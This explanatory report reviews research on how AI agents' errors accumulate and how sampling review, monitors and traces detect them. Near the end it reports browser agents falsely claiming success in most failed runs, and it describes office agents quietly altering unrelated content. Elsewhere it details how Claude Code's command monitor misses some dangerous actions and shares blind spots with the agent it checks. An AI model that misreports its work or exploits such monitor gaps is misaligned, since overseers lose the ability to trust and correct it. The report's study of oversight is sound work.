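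GPT 5.4 had one of these drops in 13.9% of its first round trips. If the risk had stayed the same for every document and every round, the formula for independent errors predicts that 22% of runs would have gone all ten rounds without a drop. The actual figure was 45%, which again suggests that the risk differed between documents or fell as edits repeated.

The measurement covers a whole round trip, so it cannot show whether a large drop came from one mistake or from many small ones made together. For example, a model that converts a ledger into euros at the wrong rate makes a single error that changes every line. Still, most of the damage came in sudden steps, so anyone comparing the document before and after each round trip would have had large changes to find.

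*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* gives the opposite account, in which tiny deviations add up. It proposes an "entropy principle", S(t) = S₀e^(αt), where S measures disorder by combining lost information, wrong results and inconsistent memory, t is the number of interaction rounds, and α is a growth rate. The paper reports more than 40,000 controlled trials and puts α at 0.0046 per round, so disorder doubles about every 150 rounds.

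The evidence for this is weak. The paper never measures the individual deviations, so it cannot show that they were small. Its growth rate is also inconsistent, since a graph of the same principle shows 0.040 for an unprotected system, which would mean doubling every 17 rounds. S also cannot grow exponentially for long, because it is a weighted average of three quantities that cannot exceed 1.

The paper's own data do not show exponential growth either. In chains where each agent passes information to the next, consistency fell from 100% at one hop to 87.4% at two, 51.8% at five and 23.5% at ten. Disorder therefore rose by about 13 points at the second hop but by an average of less than 6 points a hop between the fifth and the tenth. Many of the 40,000 trials repeated short tests, which provide little evidence of how one system changes as it ages.

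In one observation of ageing over more than 200 consecutive sessions, agents' adherence to established rules fell from 94% in the first ten sessions to 61% in sessions 180 to 200. This could be the kind of gradual drift the paper describes, but the paper gives few details of how it measured adherence. The author also works for a technology company and proposes a commercial-style protective system as the remedy.

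DELEGATE-52 is much stronger evidence about the size of errors, because it scores every round trip. But it tests document editing in fresh sessions, so it cannot rule out slow drift in agents that keep memories for months. The two studies agree on the effect of variety. The entropy paper lists task variety as something that speeds up disorder, and Laban and colleagues found that varied edits did far more damage than repeated ones.

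Scores in DELEGATE-52 also sometimes recovered. The drops in GPT 5.4's runs added up to an average of 32.7 points, but its net loss was 28.5, so later edits apparently restored some of what earlier ones had damaged. This does not fit the entropy paper's claim that unprotected systems never recover spontaneously.

### Microsoft's clarification

Laban and colleagues work at Microsoft, which sells AI systems for office work. After their paper attracted attention, the company published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. In it, Microsoft stands by the main result, a loss of roughly 19–34% for strong models over 20 interactions, but describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test. DELEGATE-52 does not measure whether a model completes its task or whether users are satisfied.

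Microsoft also points out in the note that the harness was simple and does not represent commercial products, which can add checks, specialised tools and human oversight. Microsoft expects these additions to reduce the damage, which is plausible, but it gives no measurements of how much they help. The test was also easier than real work in some ways. For instance, the documents were short and every instruction was complete, whereas people at work often leave things out and correct themselves later.

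### Newer systems

The models tested in DELEGATE-52 are no longer the latest, and scores for their successors do not seem to have been published. The final score rose quickly between models, from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, which is 16 months newer. Two other benchmarks from 2026 cover newer models, but they score single tasks, so they measure how often an agent damages a file, not how the damage builds up.

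*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 210 tasks with spreadsheets, presentations, PDFs and word-processor files. A program checked whether each file contained the requested changes and whether certain other parts were still intact. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Codex (OpenAI's coding harness) with extra written guidance for each file type, passed 67.1% of tasks. Success rates fell sharply on longer workflows and were close to zero on complex spreadsheet tasks, where many cells depend on each other.

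These results support Microsoft's point about the harness. GPT-5.5 passed 64.8% of tasks in Codex without the extra guidance, but only 13.8% when it had to use a fixed set of document tools. Jiang and colleagues also describe errors that could cause problems later. Agents completed a local edit but lost track of the rest of the document, accepted results that only looked right, or turned working formulas and tables into plain text.

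Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested three commercial agents on OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 office-editing tasks. To pass a task, an agent had to make every required change and leave everything else alone. In the September 2026 results, the strongest agent overall was Codex, running a version of GPT-6. It passed 42 of 50 easy tasks, 44 of 70 medium ones and none of the 50 hard ones, which each involved a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document. The other two agents also failed every hard task. Each agent still returned a complete set of files that opened properly in at least 92% of the hard tasks, so a monitor that checked only whether the files arrived and opened would have missed most of these failures.

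An edit can be correct when it is made and still cause an error later. In one test task, according to the person who ran the test, an agent called WorkBuddy replaced the formula for an average with a fixed number. The spreadsheet was accurate when the agent returned it, but the average would not update the next time somebody changed the underlying data.

The zero on hard tasks is less bad than it sounds, because one failed check fails the whole task. Codex's average partial score was 51 out of 100. In all eight of its failures on easy tasks, it made the requested change but also made a hidden worksheet visible. On the hard tasks, every set of files that Codex delivered failed the check for unwanted changes to document text. That check may be too strict, and Wu and Wu acknowledge that their programs may reject some legitimate edits. Nobody has yet compared the programs' verdicts with independent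 human judgements, whereas for *DocOps* a human reviewer agreed with the program in 122 of 128 cases.

### Longer tasks

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way, because AI models now complete much longer tasks than they could a year or two ago. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

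In METR's original data, the time horizon doubled around every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

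Horizons could hardly have grown this fast if errors inevitably piled up until a job failed. A task that takes a person many hours involves many steps, but a model can pass by repairing its mistakes before it finishes. Repair is easier in software tasks because the model can run the program and see what breaks. The results are therefore closer to the Python exception in DELEGATE-52 than to its average. Models remain weaker where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

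A 50% horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and unchecked work needs a much higher success rate. Suppose a model fails at a constant rate per hour of human work, as the formula for independent errors assumes. If its horizon were 20 hours (an invented figure), it would have a 3.4% chance of failing in each hour. It would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about three hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 17 minutes.

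Those shorter times are rough, because difficulty does not rise steadily with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, though difficulty rose again beyond 30 minutes. The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

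## What occasional checking misses

A company that runs an autonomous system may have someone review only a small sample of the system's actions. An error then lasts until the sample happens to include it and the reviewer recognises it.

### How long an error survives

Suppose a system takes n actions a day and gets a share p of them wrong. A reviewer checks a random share f of the actions and recognises an error in a checked action with probability d. The reviewer catches n × p × f × d errors a day on average, so the mean wait for the first catch is 1/(n × p × f × d) days. If the system takes 1,000 actions a day and gets 0.2% wrong, and the reviewer checks 1% of actions and recognises 80% of the errors among them, the mean wait is 1/0.016, or 62.5 days. At two errors a day, the system will have made about 125 errors by then.

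The wait varies a lot around that mean. The first catch comes within 43 days half the time, but one time in twenty it takes more than 187 days.

The figure of 125 errors is 1/(f × d), so only more checking or better recognition of errors can lower it. It doesn't depend on the number of actions or the error rate. A system that errs half as often goes uncaught for twice as long, so the same number of errors gets through before anyone notices.

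A recognition rate of 80% is generous. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a trial in which 203 scientific peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. If d is one third, the mean wait rises to 150 days, during which the system makes 300 errors. The average may also include kinds of error that the reviewer never recognises. If a reviewer always spots four of five equally common kinds of error and never spots the fifth, d is still 80%, but no amount of sampling will catch the fifth kind.

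### Errors that come in clusters

The formula assumes that errors arrive evenly. Suppose instead that all 60 of a month's errors fall on one bad day, perhaps because a data feed breaks. A reviewer who samples 1% of each day's actions has a 38% chance of catching at least one of them. The problem then lasts an average of 2.6 bad days and 157 errors, which is only somewhat worse than before.

Detection gets much worse if the checks are clustered too. Auditing every action on one random day in each hundred covers the same 1% of actions. With two errors every day, an audit has a 96% chance of finding at least one. But if the errors all fall on one day in 30, only one audit in 30 lands on a day with errors, and the average wait for that audit is about 3,000 days, or more than eight years.

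### What a clean sample shows

A reviewer who finds no errors learns something about the error rate, but less than it may seem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple formula for complications they have not yet seen. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", an error rate of up to about 1% is still plausible after 300 samples with no errors.

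A system with error rate p gets 300 actions right in a row with probability (1 − p)^300. If p is 1%, that probability is 4.9%, so at any higher error rate a clean sample would occur less than about one time in twenty. The 3 in the formula is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

For a system that takes 1,000 actions a day, a 1% error rate means ten errors a day. The system in the example, whose true rate is 0.2%, would pass a 300-sample review 55% of the time even if the reviewer never missed an error. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.2% takes about 1,500 clean samples, or 150 days at ten checks a day. If the reviewer recognises only a third of errors, 300 clean samples are consistent with an error rate as high as about 3%. The samples have to be random, and the count should start again whenever somebody changes the model or its instructions.

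Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same rule to work out when a person can reasonably stop checking. Checking is worthwhile as long as the error rate is above κ/(c − R), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error, c is the time lost later to an unnoticed error, and R is the time it takes to repair one caught early. If these are 5, 600 and 10 minutes, the threshold is 0.85%, and it takes 352 clean checks to be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below it. The exact numbers depend on the simplifying assumption that each further minute of looking has the same chance of revealing an error that is there.

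### Looking where errors are likely

Reviewers can also use risk-weighted sampling, which moves their checks to the actions that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if they were. Suppose the reviewer in the example has time for ten checks a day and suspects that the errors are in one group of 20 daily actions, such as refunds on opened goods. The table shows how long the reviewer waits on average to catch the first error, depending on whether the suspicion is right.

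| Ten checks a day | All errors are in the suspected group | All errors are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all actions | 62.5 days | About 62.5 days |
| All on the suspected group | 1.25 days | Never |
| Five on the group, five on the rest | 2.5 days | 122.5 days |

Splitting the checks loses little if the suspicion is right and avoids disaster if it is wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulated reviews of payments under SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When reviewers looked only at cases an AI had flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the target, even assuming the AI found every error of the kinds it could detect. Adding ordinary review raised that to 27. The AI could not detect some kinds of error, and only ordinary review covered the cases it had not flagged.

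### Control charts

Sampling can also show whether a system is getting worse. A control chart plots a measure over time with limits around its normal level, usually three standard deviations away. Reviewers treat a point outside the limits as a sign that something has changed. In the original example, the reviewer finds 0.11 errors a week on average and the upper limit is 1.1, so two catches in the same week trigger an alarm. A false alarm would occur about once every three years.

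If the error rate jumped tenfold to 2%, the reviewer would catch a first error after about six days, but one error would not show that the rate had changed. The chart would take about three weeks on average to signal the change, and the system would make roughly 450 errors in the meantime.

A control chart detects changes faster when it tracks a measure that nobody has to judge, such as the number of refunds approved. If an agent normally approves 300 of 1,000 requests a day and the decisions are independent, the limits are about 257 and 343. If approvals rose to an average of 350 a day, most days would exceed the upper limit. But two wrong refunds a day would be too few to distinguish from ordinary variation, and any errors already present when the company set the limits would count as normal.

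### People watching automation

So far d has been a fixed number, but a person's chance of spotting an error depends on what else they are doing and what they expect to see. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with a computer flight simulation. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions in which they steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

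After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions that the routine had missed. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed nearly all of these malfunctions, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. The drop therefore seems to depend on competing demands for attention, so it may apply less to someone whose whole job is to review an agent.

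There is also a dispute about what counts as complacency. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, so infrequent checking alone does not prove it. In Lijo's model, a perfectly informed worker checks less as a system improves and eventually stops. A researcher needs to know both the real error rate and how much harm a missed error does before calling someone complacent.

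People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original finding, by Wolfe and colleagues, that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. In the formula, raising the miss rate from 7% to 30% lowers d from 0.93 to 0.70 and lengthens the wait by about a third, which is much less than the delay caused by checking only 1% of actions.

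The cause of these misses is less settled than the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including a second searcher and forced slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms. All of this research concerns searching images, and reading an agent's work may be different.

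### People reviewing AI work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, more directly tested how people review an agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the visible checks, and in two it passed them but broke a requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

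Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and beginners fixed 17%.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 50% of silent defects that came right after a visible failure, and 9% when a correct task came in between. The 9% is one fix in 11 tasks done by six people, so it is very uncertain.

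Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. One participant believed this, but the basket held only two. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

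The largest test comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers in which one of each tester's permission requests was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

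At a 13.6% recognition rate, the system in the first example would make about 735 errors before anyone caught one. But the testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not harm anything of their own, and Anthropic used the result to justify replacing human approval with an automated check. Reliance on artificial tasks is a general weakness of this research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight is conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

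### How often users approve and interrupt

Records of real use avoid the artificial setting, but they rarely show whether an approval was a mistake. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so careful users would also approve most of them. The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests they are still paying some attention.

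Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the figure rises above 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increase with experience, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who no longer approve each step also have more opportunities to interrupt, and the data do not show how many errors the interruptions caught.

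A similar ambiguity affects code review. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people. The approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second. Approval of human-written code showed no such trend, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. But the agents may have improved, and the study had no record of defects found after approval, which would settle the question.

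### The loop between confidence and checking

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the attention and skill that overseers need. Since checking a small sample also misses most errors, this suggests a loop in which reviewers notice few errors, conclude that the system makes few, check less, and then notice even fewer.

The loop can leave an error permanently undetected. Suppose the manager in the first example halves the share of actions checked after every 60 days without a catch. The expected number of catches is 0.96 in the first 60 days, 0.48 in the next, and so on, so the total never exceeds 1.92. The chance that nobody ever catches an error is e^(−1.92), or about 15%. If the manager kept checking 1% of actions, somebody would eventually catch one.

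Researchers have measured some parts of the loop. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people miss many errors and stay confident when they do, although their confidence did not rise. Lijo tested the next step in the loop, how belief affects checking, with an AI reviewer that compared figures in a draft with company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when given the true rate. The test used only one AI model, with explicit costs in its instructions. In people, Muir and Moray's experiments with a simulated plant linked higher trust to less monitoring.

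The complete loop is an inference, because none of these studies follows the same people from missed errors to greater confidence to less checking while also tracking the system's true error rate. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues further suggests that careless human feedback could be passed on to models through training, but it doesn't measure this either.

There is some evidence that feedback interrupts the loop. When Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before the next three, the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for part of the increase.

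### Monitoring every action

One response is to have software check everything instead of sampling. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil-society groups, argues for this in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. The paper defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or alerts a person. The need for it grows with the stakes of an action, how hard the action is to undo, and how much freedom the agent has, for example to choose its own tools or keep memories between sessions.

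The formula shows that checking more actions can make up for recognising fewer errors. A monitor that checks every action but recognises only 10% of errors first catches one after an average of five days and ten errors, compared with 62.5 days and 125 errors for the reviewer, who recognises errors much more reliably but checks only 1% of actions.

Monitoring can also start with the actions that matter most. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the example system would take eight irreversible actions a day, few enough for a person to check them all.

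Partnership on AI concedes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. False alarms are a particular problem when errors are rare. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a monitor that screens an agent's commands in two stages. The first stage, which is quick and cautious, wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reviews the flagged actions with more careful reasoning, and reduced wrong flags to 0.4%. However, the full system missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

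On a day with 1,000 actions, two of them errors, the first stage alone would raise about 85 false alarms. Both stages together would raise four, and about 30% of all alarms would be real. A false alarm does not always take up a person's time, because Claude Code usually sends the refusal back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

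In the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the total to 943. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and a less obvious mistake, such as a refund outside the policy, may be much harder for a monitor to recognise.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

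If the monitor is a language model, it may miss the same errors the agent makes. For those errors d is close to zero, so even checking every action barely helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap, especially among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Anthropic's monitor is a Claude model checking a Claude agent. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the monitor so that they can't sway its judgement, but this does not remove weaknesses that come from shared training.

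Adding monitors helps less than their number suggests because they often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave the same items to nine AI judges and measured an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)r) for k judges with correlation r, gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Using a different type of model as a judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built to make decisions were wrong in largely the same places.

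*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. Combining reviewers probably also increases the number of false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

All seven errors that every reviewer missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Agents make the same kind of error when they skip a required step. A monitor that checks each action as it happens has no action to flag, so someone has to compare a random sample of finished jobs with a list of what each job should contain.

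## Working out what a system did

Once somebody notices an error, the investigation usually starts with the trace. A good trace can show exactly where a job went wrong, but it can also lack the fact investigators most need.

### What a trace holds and what it leaves out

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed agent runs with unusually full traces. For each step, the trace records which agent acted, everything that agent received, its response, and each tool call with its arguments, result and status. For the whole run, it records the task, the prompts, the list of tools and the system's code.

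Many traces hold much less. Some keep what the agents wrote but not what they read, which makes failures much harder to explain. The best method that relied on reading alone found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases with full traces, and in 17% without the agents' inputs and the information about the system.

Even a full trace records what a tool returned, not the condition of the system behind it. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) examines 147 incidents on a platform where agents write and repair software. In one incident, a test counted the events that a component had published. Nothing cleared the event log between runs, so after four hours it held 21 events, and the test failed because it included old ones in its count. The component's code was correct, and no change to it could have made the test pass.

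Earlier work by other agents can also make it hard to work out why a system failed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a test called ChainSWE, in which coding agents repaired a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the testers restored the code to a correct state before each repair, but only 36.5% when each repair started from the code left by earlier ones. A trace of the last repair would not contain the earlier mistakes.

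A trace may also fail to show which context the agent had discarded. When a conversation grows too long for the model, many agents replace the older messages with a summary. If the trace keeps the full conversation but not the summary, an investigator will read facts that the model no longer had.

A trace usually names the model, but the name is of little use for testing once the provider has changed or withdrawn that version. One developer had recorded 89 runs of a browser agent built on Llama 3.3 70B when the company hosting the model removed it. The traces still exist, but the developer could not test a repair on the same service.

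### A query that groups by the wrong key

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, describe an analyst who wants to know in which region the average active customer brought in the most revenue last quarter, not counting trial accounts. The agent writes a database query, which runs without error but groups customers by the region of their sales office instead of their own region. Four invented customers show the effect:

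| Customer | Customer's region | Sales office's region | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | North | €100 |
| B | North | South | €800 |
| C | South | South | €200 |
| D | South | South | €200 |

The North averages €450 per customer and the South €200 when grouped by customer region, but the North averages €100 and the South €400 when grouped by office region. The agent uses office region, so it reports that the South leads with €400 per customer, when the right answer is the North with €450.

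Some of the records that the company might keep would expose the mistake, and others would not:

| Record | What it contains | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Job status | The query ran and returned two rows | No |
| Agent's summary | "The South has the highest average revenue" | No |
| Text of the query | An instruction to group by office region | Yes, to a reader who knows which region the analyst meant |
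| Plan written before the query | An instruction to group by customer region | Yes, because software can see that the plan and the query disagree |
| Copy of the data as it stood | The four rows above | Only if someone runs a corrected query on it |

Dutta and Moharir call the written plan an execution contract. It lists the tables, filters, grouping and calculation that the agent intends to use. If the agent misunderstood the request, comparing the query with the plan would not reveal the mistake, because both would contain the same wrong key. Somebody would have to compare the plan with the analyst's question.

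A wrong query can also return the right answer. If customer B's sales office were in the North, both groupings would give the North €450. The mistake would stay hidden until a customer signed up with an office in another region.

Dutta and Moharir propose judging the computation separately from the answer. A trace has integrity if it sets out the computation explicitly and a reviewer can inspect all of it. The computation must also run, refer to columns that exist, perform the operations the user asked for, and give the same result again on the same data, and the final answer must follow from it. They tested a simplified version of these checks on 100 database questions, using Claude Haiku 4.5 with three prompts. Of the 66 correct answers, 35 came with a trace that failed the checks.

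That figure probably overstates the problem, because the checker compared each query with a reference query and sometimes rejected a valid alternative. The paper's counts also suggest the checks were a poor guide to correctness. Among the queries that ran, 25% of those that passed gave the right answer (31 of 122), compared with 28% of those that failed (35 of 127). The case for keeping the query and the plan is sound, but this experiment doesn't show that an automatic checker can tell good computations from bad ones.

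### Finding the step that caused the failure

The revenue error involves a single query. In a longer job, an investigator has to find which of many steps caused the failure, and which component took it. This is failure attribution, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Establish what the right result would have been.
2. Follow the wrong result back through the steps that used it to the point where it first appears.
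3. For each suspect step, ask whether correcting it would have made the job succeed.
4. Blame the earliest step for which the answer is yes, and the agent that took it.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct ranking, with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent compared the two lists, but it left out *Demon Slayer* and included the film in eleventh place instead. At step 19, the agents gave the answer as five, but the right answer was six. The decisive error was at step 16, although the failure only became visible at step 19.

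*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, the standard test of this skill. It is built from 184 failures by 127 systems of cooperating agents. Most of the systems were generated automatically for a particular question, and one was a mature system designed by hand. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure, which took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

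Zhang and colleagues then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to find the same agents and steps. The best method for naming the agent was to give the model the whole log at once, which produced the right answer 53.5% of the time. For naming the step, giving it the log one step at a time worked best, with 14.2% of answers right.

Results have improved a great deal since then. Deng and colleagues use a model that maps which steps used information from which others before it names a cause for the failure. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train a small model on the internal activity of a larger model reading the log.

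| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Zhang and colleagues, best of each kind | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Jin and colleagues | Not reported | 41.6% |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text logs | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 1,251 text logs | Jin and colleagues | Not reported | 91.4% |

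Newer models explain only part of the gain on Who&When. The original step-by-step method found 27.2% of the decisive steps when run with GLM-5.2, the same recent model that Deng and colleagues used.

The high scores on Who&When Pro are weaker evidence of how well methods diagnose real failures. Each failure in the benchmark has one known cause, because the failures were made by replaying a run up to a chosen step and planting a single error there. Jin and colleagues also trained their method on other logs from the same benchmark. On the natural failures in Who&When, the best published method still picks the wrong step almost half the time.

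### Why the step is harder to find than the agent

Identifying the step that caused a failure is harder than identifying the agent responsible, partly because a log has more steps than agents. On the hand-designed system in Who&When, a random guess is right 12% of the time for the agent and 4% for the step. An investigator can also identify an agent from its general behaviour, but identifying the exact step requires details of what the agent knew at that moment. When Chen and colleagues restored the missing inputs and system information, accuracy rose by a relative 76% for steps and 22% for agents.

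Errors also spread to neighbouring steps, which then look as wrong as the step where the error began. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRCA*, found that several existing methods scored an average of 22 percentage points higher on the shorter Who&When logs if a guess one step away counted as correct. They conclude that these methods confuse the step that starts an error with those that pass it on. This is plausible, although the shorter logs have at most ten steps, so a guess will often land one step away by chance.

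Long logs are even harder. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the hand-designed system's logs by length, step accuracy fell to nearly zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps.

People disagree about which step caused a failure, too. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the steps that caused each of 289 failures, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might accept its attempt to write code. Kim and colleagues argue that language models seemed bad at attribution only because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because later methods did much better when scored against the same single answers.

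Benchmarks use different rules to decide which step to blame for a failure. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 4, and a reviewing agent that should catch the error approves it at step 6. The Who&When rule assigns the failure to step 4, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the job. The TraceElephant rule assigns it to step 6, because the job was still recoverable until the reviewer missed the error. A company that wants to prevent a repeat would benefit from examining both steps.

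Blaming the wrong component can cause new damage when agents repair each other's work. In one incident that Shaikh and colleagues describe, two components had caused a failure, but the platform sent five to fix it. The other three changed working code and broke it. The team that runs the platform diagnosed its own incidents, but in most cases confirmed the cause by undoing the repair and watching the failure return.

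### Rerunning the job

Whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Most methods don't test this and instead ask a model to read the trace and imagine the alternative. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a reader of the trace cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They cite an earlier catalogue of agent failures, which found that agents often skip verification in successful runs too, so a skipped check in a failed run may be unrelated to the failure.

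The alternative is to restore the system to the moment before the suspect step, change only that step, and let the job continue. Restoring a system exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved the same way, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Saving that position too removed every difference.

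That experiment did not involve a language model, and the final grade was the same every time, so it is unclear how much such differences matter in practice. A language model adds more variation because it may choose different actions from the same starting point. One successful rerun after correcting a step is therefore weak evidence that the step caused the failure. An investigator would need to repeat the job several times with the correction and several times without it, then compare the success rates.

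Reruns have helped only a little so far, raising step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% in tests by Chen and colleagues. They are also risky outside a test environment, since rerunning a refund job could pay the customer twice.

### The agent's own report

Asking the agent what it did is much quicker. How far its answer can be trusted depends on how often it reports success after failing. Suppose an agent fails at 100 of 1,000 jobs and reports every success correctly. If it also claims success for 65 of the failures, 6.7% of its success reports are false, compared with 0.6% if it does so for five.

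The developer who lost access to Llama 3.3 70B also tested browser agents built on Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b. Each model attempted each of four tasks 20 times, and a separate program checked the state of the web page afterwards. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent failed but reported success. Five runs reached the step limit without a conclusion. No agent reported that it had failed, so the reports could not be used to tell success from failure on these tasks.

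Both models logged in to a website correctly every time, but on a task that involved counting elements they falsely claimed success in 38 of 40 runs. When the developer deliberately broke the login session halfway through, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. It seems to have detected an obvious failure but missed subtle ones.

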